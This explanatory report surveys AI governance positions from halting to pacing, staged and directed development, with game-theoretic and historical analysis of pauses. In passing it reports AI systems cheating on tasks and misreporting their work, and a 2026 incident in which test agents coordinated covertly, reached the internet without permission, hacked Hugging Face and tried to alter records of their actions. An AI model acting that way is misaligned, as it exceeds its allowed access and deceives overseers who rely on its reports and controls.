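# Between halting AI and unrestrained progress: managed, directed and staged development

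## The range of positions between stopping AI and leaving it unrestrained

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, company heads and politicians have argued over whether AI development should stop, slow down, change direction or continue without special limits. The argument is mainly about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China.

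Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023, took about 10^25 FLOP. Compute matters to policy because it comes from specialised chips, which governments can count, unlike ideas. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Developers train a model and then test it, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so a model can pass its tests and still have learned something they did not want. Nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and much of the disagreement below stems from different guesses about this.

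### AI in late 2026

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the share of approved code written by AI at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The best systems finish research tasks that take human experts hours or days, but they sometimes cheat on tasks and misreport what they did. GPT-6 also fails some debugging problems that OpenAI's experienced researchers can solve.

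This is the beginning of recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. "Full" RSI needs no human involvement. AI systems that can do research add to a developer's workforce. Once they reach expert level at today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas the companies now employ thousands. That workforce would design successors that are better and cheaper to run, enlarging the workforce again.

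Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on *r*, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. If *r* is below 1, good ideas become scarce faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But the need for compute to run experiments may well slow it, as may training runs, which can take three months or more. There is also little data on which tasks will be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues think the gains so far fall short of the threshold for such rapid acceleration, but that newer systems are probably getting close to it.

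Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he lists the risks as loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Chan and colleagues add that a state or company with a sudden large lead in AI could escape the checks that other institutions place on it.

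Loss of control stopped being purely hypothetical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same tendencies.

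### Who wants what

Stop AI, a civil-resistance group, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. It argues that no experiment could show that such a system will stay safe for ever, so nobody should build one. It also wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above GPT-4's level, which would now include the ordinary chatbots that people use at work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, proposes a less absolute halt. In MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour a worldwide halt on frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence" that it can resume without catastrophe, and they think this could take decades.

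A pause is a temporary stop, but a pause with a condition attached can become a halt if the condition is never met. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposed pausing the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. The group concedes that the alignment problem may have no solution, and says that if it has none, nobody should ever train such systems. Since no one yet knows whether the problem can be solved, no one knows whether the proposed pause would end. People also disagreed about what to call an October 2025 proposal to prohibit superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work). Newspapers called it a ban, but one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require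 adequate safety measures, as The Decoder reported.

Amodei argues for pacing, which means slowing the improvement of capabilities without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but says that developers need to slow down enough to steer safely. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly said they agreed with the first essay, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

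Staged development lets work continue until it reaches a step whose safety conditions have not been met. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, takes this approach in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. Under the treaty, countries would stop only once AI reached specified dangerous capabilities. The Observatory offers this as an alternative to PauseAI's immediate global pause, which many people find politically unpalatable. Directed development changes what gets built, or in what order, without changing the overall speed. Its best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, who argues for "defensive acceleration", which means putting money and talent into technologies that protect people, so that defences arrive before the attacks. Barnett and Scher doubt that this can work for biological weapons, which look much easier to make than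 to defend against.

Pure advocates of unrestrained progress are harder to find. The nearest with real power is US President Donald Trump, who answered the September 2026 calls for a slowdown by blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Yet according to Amodei, a later White House accord recommended putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, which is a form of restraint. Others want both speed and heavy state control. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has described a US government project that would race to build advanced AI first, which is about as far as one can get from either a pause or leaving companies alone.

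### Speed, kind, conditions and control

A single line from "stop" to "go" cannot hold Aschenbrenner and Buterin, because the people in this debate are answering four different questions.

Positions also differ on how fast capabilities should improve. Amodei would welcome an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, while PauseAI wants no progress above its line until the condition is met. People who want AI to arrive sooner may also favor pacing. The writer Venkatesh Rao argues for it on their behalf in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), whose subtitle gives the principle that "smooth AI is fast AI".

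Positions differ on which kinds of AI people should build. PauseAI would leave narrow systems alone, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Stop AI would also ban AI-generated pictures, sound and text. Someone could agree with either group about frontier models but find its rule on other kinds of AI unreasonable.

Positions on AI development differ in what they require before the next step. PauseAI asks for a guarantee of safety, Barnett and Scher ask for justified confidence, and Amodei asks that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that third parties confirm it. These are very different burdens of proof, and the choice among them can determine how fast development proceeds. If no one can ever guarantee the safety of a powerful AI system, a rule that demands a guarantee would halt development.

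The proposals also differ on who should decide. PauseAI wants an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, under a treaty that every UN member signs. Amodei starts with companies and democratic governments and brings in China afterwards. Stop AI would create a US federal agency whose members must already believe that controlling superhuman AI is impossible, which would settle that question in advance. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute (the group behind the October 2025 call), complains in Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* that the companies and their founders chose the present path and asked almost nobody else. In the institute's US poll, which accompanied *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.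 The institute campaigns on this issue, so the wording of the questions may have lowered that figure, but support would still be low even if the wording had a fair amount of influence.

### Why one developer rarely slows alone

Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, write that a frontier company is free to slow down tomorrow, but that it faces pressure not to from rivals at home and in China, the profit motive, and a White House that does not want to lose the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI has postponed its sale. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, says the companies are in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

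The structure is easiest to see with two developers, A and B. The numbers are illustrative. The first in each pair is A's, and higher is better.

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by continuing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party's best individual choice leads to a result that none of them wants.

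Fear of catastrophe may not be enough to make both developers slow. Suppose an uncontrolled AI would hurt everybody, taking *x* points from each developer if either continues. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 − *x* by continuing, so A prefers to slow once *x* exceeds 1. But if B continues, A gets 1 − *x* by slowing and 2 − *x* by continuing. Continuing is then better by one point *however large x is*, because A faces the danger either way. When *x* exceeds 1, game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, both slowing and both continuing, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. This is why so much of the practical debate concerns verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to a limit. A would slow without having to trust B if joining the race added enough danger to take more than one further point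 from A, since slowing would then be better for A even while B continues.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies game theory to states and likewise finds that the crucial variable is the estimated harm from losing control. A smaller prize for the winner and more doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also make a moratorium more attractive to a self-interested government. The paper concludes that competition still dominates but that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that AI will be harder to coordinate on than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons were, though it presents this as a qualitative assessment, not a proof.

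PauseAI and Anthropic both see a problem with one party pausing alone. PauseAI says that nobody can expect a country or company to give up its competitive advantage for long if others do not, and concludes that the pause must be global. Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is", according to a news report quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive concludes that the industry should slow down together.

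### Too early to know, too late to change

Timing is a separate difficulty. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

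Amodei's case for pacing AI now, and not earlier, rests on where AI stands in this dilemma. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) recalls that Silicon Valley did not heed a March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month halt on AI training. Amodei thinks the halt made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous behaviour, and compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers could use the extra time to study such behaviour. This argument is convenient for a company that spent the intervening years building models, but that does not make it wrong. Waiting has also made slowing down more disruptive, which is the other side of the dilemma. Connor Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI will reach as much as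 2.5% of US GDP in 2027, so a decision to slow down would now hit the whole American economy.

RSI sharpens the dilemma because it could shorten the time between learning what a system can do and losing the chance to act on it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock warn that governments that wait for unmistakable evidence before building their capacity to act will probably miss their best chance of a measured response. They want governments to begin with policies that add a good deal of safety with little harm to innovation. Where such policies exist, governments can adopt them without first deciding how fast AI should advance, but these policies do not help with choices where safety and speed conflict.

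### Which conditions favour which strategy

In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Sammy Martin and colleagues (2024) compare three broad approaches and try to say when each makes sense. Under *Cooperative Development*, national and international rules give trustworthy developers a lead, which they use to build and spread defensive AI. This is close to what this report calls managed development, with some directed development. Under *Strategic Advantage*, the US or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to a dominant position. A *Global Moratorium* slows or pauses frontier development worldwide above a certain level of capability.

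The comparison rests on two unknowns. One is how hard alignment is. The other is how long it will be until transformative AI, which they define as systems able to replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Simplified a little, their preferences look like this:

| Alignment is | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if the time is extremely short | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
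| Moderately hard | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development with much stronger oversight, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

The reasoning behind the bottom row is that if nobody can align the technology, it does not matter who builds it first, and racing is suicidal. Long timelines make cooperation workable because they give research and institutions time to catch up. Martin and colleagues treat Cooperative Development as the default wherever it can work, because it has the fewest dangers of its own and is the easiest to abandon for another strategy. They also rank it as the easiest of the three to enact, and a moratorium as the hardest.

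The table is a reliable guide only if all three strategies are feasible and the reader knows which cell the world is in, which nobody does. Someone who thinks alignment is probably easy, but sees a one-in-five chance that it is very hard, cannot simply follow the top row, because a mistaken race could do far more harm than a mistaken moratorium. But a moratorium that holds back only the careful developers could be worse than none. The categories are also less clear-cut than they look. Martin and colleagues list Anthropic among the supporters of Cooperative Development, while Barnett and Scher trace the idea of a racing US national project partly to Amodei.

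The left-hand column, which covers short timelines, should trouble anyone drawn to a middle position, because Cooperative Development does worse there than its rivals at every level of difficulty. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. That is not the same as replacing every remote worker, but it suggests that short timelines deserve a lot of weight. A defender of managed development can dispute the forecast or argue that policy can change the timeline. Pacing relies on the second reply, but the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain would not by itself move the world very far toward the right-hand columns.

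## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

The best-known attempt to gain time for AI safety asked for much less than the year or two that Amodei wants. On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the institute replied that this point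 had arrived.

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by the compute used in a training run, and said the pause would not affect other AI research or products already on the market. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Decoder also found three researchers from Google's DeepMind among the signatories. Somebody also added false names, so the institute had to tighten its checks.

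### What the laboratories did

None of the leading laboratories paused. When an interviewer asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, why he couldn't email his engineers and tell them to stop, he answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without governments, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*. Altman agreed with parts of the letter but thought it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Six months without large training runs might therefore have delayed OpenAI very little.

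Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* that Musk, who had just signed the letter, had reportedly set up a company called X.AI and bought thousands of AI chips to build his own model. In September, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) called the supposed pause "more like a firing gun", and the Future of Life Institute admitted that a pause "never materialized".

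The letter had more success in politics. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits it with making it normal to express deep fears about AI. Members of the European Parliament promised rules for very powerful AI partly in response, though they found the letter "unnecessarily alarmist". In Albergotti's *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Semafor, 2023), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. He said this in hindsight, but the letter included no method of verification, so it looks more like an attempt to start negotiations than a plan. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

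The episode made many people doubt that any pause could work. It is good evidence that competing companies will not stop just because someone asks them to. But the letter did not change the incentives in the two-developer game, because no company faced a penalty for continuing and none could check whether its rivals had stopped. A binding agreement could change both, but nobody tried one. The letter's fallback was a government moratorium, which no government imposed. This is weak evidence about what governments would do now, because in 2023 they had seen little of the behaviour that now worries people.

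Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, and he wrote in December 2026 that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause alone. He would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). But he rates the chances as "very low", especially of keeping it in place for long. Companies may also pause briefly over concerns about their own systems. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

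### What six months could achieve

The institute listed plenty of uses for the pause: safety protocols, new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability law and public money for safety research. A common complaint was still that nobody could say what the time was for, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, asked for "a coherent reason". This was a little unfair, but the listed measures would not fit into six months. The institute conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer" and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. One technology executive, in ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?*, compared six months to "throwing a brick into the Grand Canyon". The technical goal was no easier to meet. In September 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki still believed that "no lab has solved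 alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Later in 2023, researchers and campaigners who mostly thought AI dangerous held an online debate about pausing it, and nobody defended the six-month version. Some preferred to save the pause until just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have stronger models to study. That would be a better use of six months, but only if someone could recognise when that point was near. David Manheim, a policy researcher, wanted governments to pause frontier training until they had set up an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would approve small systems with little scrutiny and examine frontier models for signs of danger. Tegmark also called for "an FDA for AI". In The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*, he wants a pause on stronger models until they meet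 agreed safety standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, had argued from the start that the letter did not go nearly far enough and that scaling should stop entirely until researchers solved alignment.

Manheim and Tegmark give the pause a clear purpose, but only by giving up the fixed end date. The institute had relied on the pause being short to answer another objection.

### Careful developers stop and others go on

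The developers most worried about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause. If they stop while others continue, they lose part of their lead to developers who care less about safety. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause, expected the least safety-conscious researchers to move to laboratories in countries that had not joined it, and expected illegal projects to rent computers there.

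The Future of Life Institute replied that very few developers could train such models, that all of them should pause together, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It also thought the laboratories would privately welcome a joint commitment, because it would relieve the pressure on each of them. These answers are reasonable for a six-month pause. In a longer pause, a country that is two years ahead can wait a little under two years without losing first place, but it has to know how large its lead is. If it overestimates the lead, it could wait too long and be overtaken.

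Supporters of a government-backed pause wanted states to monitor AI chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not join. Tegmark called the problem of China "overhyped" because the Communist Party wants control and has cracked down on its technology companies harder than the US has. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, pointed to China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can slow releases. But a government can keep a chatbot from the public and still want its laboratories to train the next one as fast as possible.

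### What accumulates during a pause

During a ban on large training runs, chip makers can still improve their chips and researchers can still think of better training methods. When the ban ends, developers can use all of these improvements at once. People call this stock of unused capability an overhang. Gradual progress lets researchers find faults in slightly weaker systems first, and people worry that a sudden jump in capability would skip those systems.

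How bad this is depends heavily on the length of the pause. Matthew Barnett (a different Barnett from the co-author of MIRI's proposal) noted in the 2023 debate that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. He also cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that, in computer vision, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. Taking two and a half years for the first figure and supposing that both trends continue during a pause, the same budget would go further by these factors:

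| Length of pause | Cheaper computation | Better methods | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 1.7 | 6.3 | 11 |
| 10 years | 16 | about 10,000 | about 165,000 |

So the objection is weak against the 2023 letter but fairly strong against a pause of several years. The estimates for better methods are probably too high, because researchers who cannot train large models cannot test their ideas on them, and the computer-vision trend may not apply to other systems. But developers could make the jump bigger by stockpiling chips during the pause.

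An overhang also does not cancel the delay. Most of these improvements would have arrived without a pause, and developers would have used them sooner. The pause replaces earlier, smaller steps with a later, larger one. A government could make that later step smaller by raising the compute limit in stages instead of lifting it all at once. Belrose doubted that politicians would have the patience for this once countries outside the pause began to catch up.

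### Pauses that do not end

Matthew Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do more harm than good, and worried mainly that it would not stay brief. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose indefinite legal restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years. Two earlier moratoria were followed by lasting restrictions. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, announced after the Fukushima accident in 2011, became part of a complete phase-out. The 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty that is still in force.

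Barnett expected the same for AI because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe, particularly one that might hide its intentions. Each year of waiting would also enlarge the overhang, which would make resuming more frightening. Meanwhile, people would go without the medicines and wealth that AI could bring.

The institute's favourite precedent is a pause that did end. Biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) in the 1970s, agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference of 1975, and went back to work. But a footnote to the letter also lists human cloning and the editing of inheritable human genes as technologies that society has paused. Barnett counts both among the bans that may never end, so they are probably poor examples to use in arguing for a temporary pause.

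Manheim replied that governments would be unlikely to keep a restriction once everyone agreed that it no longer served a purpose. People who share Yudkowsky's view of alignment would accept a pause of decades anyway. A lasting ban is also not obviously a mistake, since the ban on above-ground nuclear tests has lasted partly because fallout is still harmful. Germany's reactors are a better example for Barnett, because a temporary measure there outlasted its stated term and grew into a much larger one. A pause is less likely to do the same if its terms specify in advance what evidence would end it, and the standard "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" does not specify any.

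### From six months to no fixed date

The Future of Life Institute's next big call, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, had no time limit. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. It came out on 22 October 2025 with over 800 signers, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the count later passed 134,000. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signers as the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates and major figures from the left and the right. In the institute's US poll, 64% agreed that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

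*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* interprets the statement as a way to make opposition to superintelligence common knowledge without asking for a particular short-term policy. The lack of a specific policy probably helped the statement attract such a mixed group, but it also makes the statement harder to apply than the 2023 letter. A company can tell when a training run will use more compute than GPT-4's did, but nobody can tell in advance which run will produce superintelligence.

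Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, returned to a limit that governments could enforce. At the DealBook Summit in New York in November 2026, he proposed an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more reliable and helping to patch critical infrastructure. Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but he said that companies had blocked them for years and that "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*. His plan gives developers a more practical use for the time than the 2023 letter did, and income from existing models would make compliance cheaper. It does not remove Barnett's worry,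 because the pause would be indefinite from the start.

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems exaggerated for the first few years of a ban. The biggest training runs need enormous data centres, which Tegmark told Albergotti use megawatts of power and are visible from space. Only a few companies make the chips. Inspectors could monitor the data centres and chip sales without monitoring ordinary people.

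Hodak's objection gets stronger as training gets cheaper. GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million to train. If the trends in the table continued, matching it ten years later would cost about $600, and a government that wanted to prevent that would have to monitor home computers. The cost would be higher if the ban slowed research or governments restricted chips, but Barnett estimated that even an elevenfold rise in hardware prices might gain governments only about a decade. Tegmark accepts that people will eventually find ways to build powerful AI with far less hardware, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts. An indefinite pause is therefore much harder to defend against Hodak's objection than one that ends while dangerous training still needs a data centre.

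## Does caution make sense if development cannot be stopped?

Many people who worry about AI also expect someone to build superintelligence eventually, whatever the rest of the world does. The falling cost of training gives them one reason to think so, because it makes any lasting ban harder to enforce. Critics ask why such people bother with caution at all. The simplest version of the complaint goes like this:

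1. Nobody can stop AI development.
2. If nobody can stop it, caution cannot change how it turns out.
3. So caution is pointless.

Step 2 is false. Nobody can stop a hurricane, but people still board up their windows. Even if superintelligence is certain to arrive, people can affect how soon it arrives, whether better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases come first, and how thoroughly developers test it.

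However, boarding up a window does not put anyone at a disadvantage against the neighbours. A company that spends three extra months on safety tests may lose customers to one that does not. Critics can therefore make a much better argument:

1. Competition between companies and between countries makes a halt impossible.
2. The same competition punishes anyone who slows down.
3. So a slowdown large enough to matter needs a coalition that can restrain everybody who would gain by going faster.
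4. A coalition that strong could also enforce a halt.
5. So either a halt is possible after all, or the only possible slowdowns are too small to matter.

The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary, similarly argues that Amodei's own case for slowing down explains why doing so is "nearly impossible".

This is a problem for people who take a middle position but would prefer a halt, and ask for caution only because they think a halt is out of reach. Amodei does not face it, because he calls stopping undesirable as well as infeasible. He would have no reason to want a halt even if he learned that a coalition could achieve one. Those who would prefer a halt need a slowdown that is useful but easier to get than a halt. Whether one exists depends on who supposedly cannot stop AI and on how large the slowdown is.

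### One company, one country or anyone

"AI cannot be stopped" can mean that no single company can stop it, that no single country can, or that nobody can, even by acting together. People often give evidence for one of the weaker claims and then conclude that nobody can.

Any company can stop its own AI development, even though none can stop development worldwide. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes on this subject in a personal capacity, distinguishes two ways of holding back alone. A developer can "burn a lead", using its head start to work on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. A developer that drops out can still publish safety research, but those still in the race remain as dangerous as before. Olson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Anthropic could give up frontier research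 and still be very valuable, because so many businesses have yet to work out how to use existing models. This would probably work for a while, though customers might leave once rivals had much better models.

A company could also go first at less risk to itself. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if the others do not follow. It would then lose only the time the trial took. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the pause was working, and companies do not usually act on such evidence.

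China could carry on if the United States stopped, which is a good objection to an American halt but not to a joint one. Scott Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of this confusion. One speaker keeps proposing that both countries pause, and the other keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter of a pause admits that China might refuse to join or might cheat, but those are separate objections. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) combines the two kinds of pause. The United States would pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing.

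A government can also do a lot within its own borders. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation but has more hope for it than for international agreements, because one of a state's main jobs is to solve coordination problems between private companies. He would make it illegal to take a dangerous step until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards, as regulators already do for aircraft. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

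To show that nobody can stop AI, a critic would have to rule out every possible coalition, including one led by the United States and China. In reply to such critics, Carlsmith cites the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. This is good evidence that governments can make enormous efforts, but the Allies were fighting their main rivals, not making an agreement with them. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for a few years, and perhaps a fair bit longer, but he doubts that it could do so for decades.

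His main reason is that algorithms keep improving. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, but AI systems that do research could speed it up again. So even if nobody can stop AI for good, a coalition may well be able to stop it for three years, which is longer than the year or two Amodei wants.

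### What a slowdown asks of each party

How much a developer loses by slowing down depends on how much it slows. A month's delay is a smaller loss than giving up frontier AI altogether, and a leader that delays by less than its lead stays in first place. Short slowdowns therefore need no coalition. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises much of Amodei's strategy but agrees that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. A leader can also lose the benefit of its lead if everyone speeds up to build a lead that would let them slow down later.

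Longer slowdowns do need a coalition, but it may not have to be strong enough to enforce a halt. If the leader keeps improving its algorithms at half the usual rate instead of stopping, the secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute needs nearly four and a half years to catch up, because the leader is still advancing. Inspections might therefore be good enough to protect a slowdown even if they are too weak to protect a halt.

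A slowdown is in another respect harder to run than a halt. Inspectors enforcing a halt only have to check that nobody is doing the forbidden work. If development continues in stages, someone must also decide when the next stage is safe, which Carlsmith calls "green-lighting". A company can show its methods to a regulator in its own country without giving them to its competitors. But if an international body included Chinese staff, the American government would expect its secrets to reach China, and China would have the same worry about American staff. The methods disclosed for each approval could then help the secret projects that the agreement was meant to hold back. Countries would therefore give up less under staged development than under a halt, but they would have to reveal more. Rules that limit only speed, such as a fixed waiting period, mostly avoid this problem because nobody has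 to judge whether a model is safe.

The critics are right about some very large slowdowns. *an ai slowdown is better than a pause* proposes slowing AI development so that the amount of progress made in 2025 would take five to ten years, starting as soon as possible and continuing until superintelligence arrives. The advantage is that nobody has to choose when to begin or end a pause. But at least for the next few years, a developer that goes five or ten times slower gives up nearly as much as one that stops, so the proposal would need nearly as strong a coalition as a pause would.

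The remaining complaint is that smaller slowdowns are only gestures. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) imagines someone driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Slowing to 50 km/h is not enough, and the driver needs to stop. After reading Amodei's second essay, Häggström decided that 85 km/h would have better represented the slowdown Amodei was offering.

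The comparison is good, but it does not prove that only stopping works. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs nearly 30 metres to stop, so slowing to that speed does not help a driver who can see only two metres ahead. At walking pace, the car can stop within that distance, and the driver can find the edge without going over it. Similarly, slowing AI development helps if warning signs appear early enough for people to act on them and they are then able to stop.

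Lifland's modelling suggests that the waiting period of 60 to 90 days which Amodei recommends would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, though this estimate is very uncertain. Two months could help a great deal if AI systems were by then doing reliable alignment research. But Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, so the other parts of his plan would have to provide most of the delay.

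### When pausing serves a state's own interest

The critics also overlook that competition does not always reward going faster. As the earlier example of two developers showed, it need not do so when an accident would hurt both of them. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and only 10% if neither rushes. You have good reason to rush if the rival is already rushing, because you would be a little safer and would prefer to be in charge. But starting a race when the rival is not rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

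Whether starting a race is worth it depends on how much you dislike your rival. On a scale where extinction is 0 and a world led by your country is 1, waiting is the better choice as long as the rival's world is worth more than about 0.11. This assumes that if neither country rushes, the result is halfway between your world and the rival's. You would prefer to start the race only if you thought living under the rival was almost as bad as extinction.

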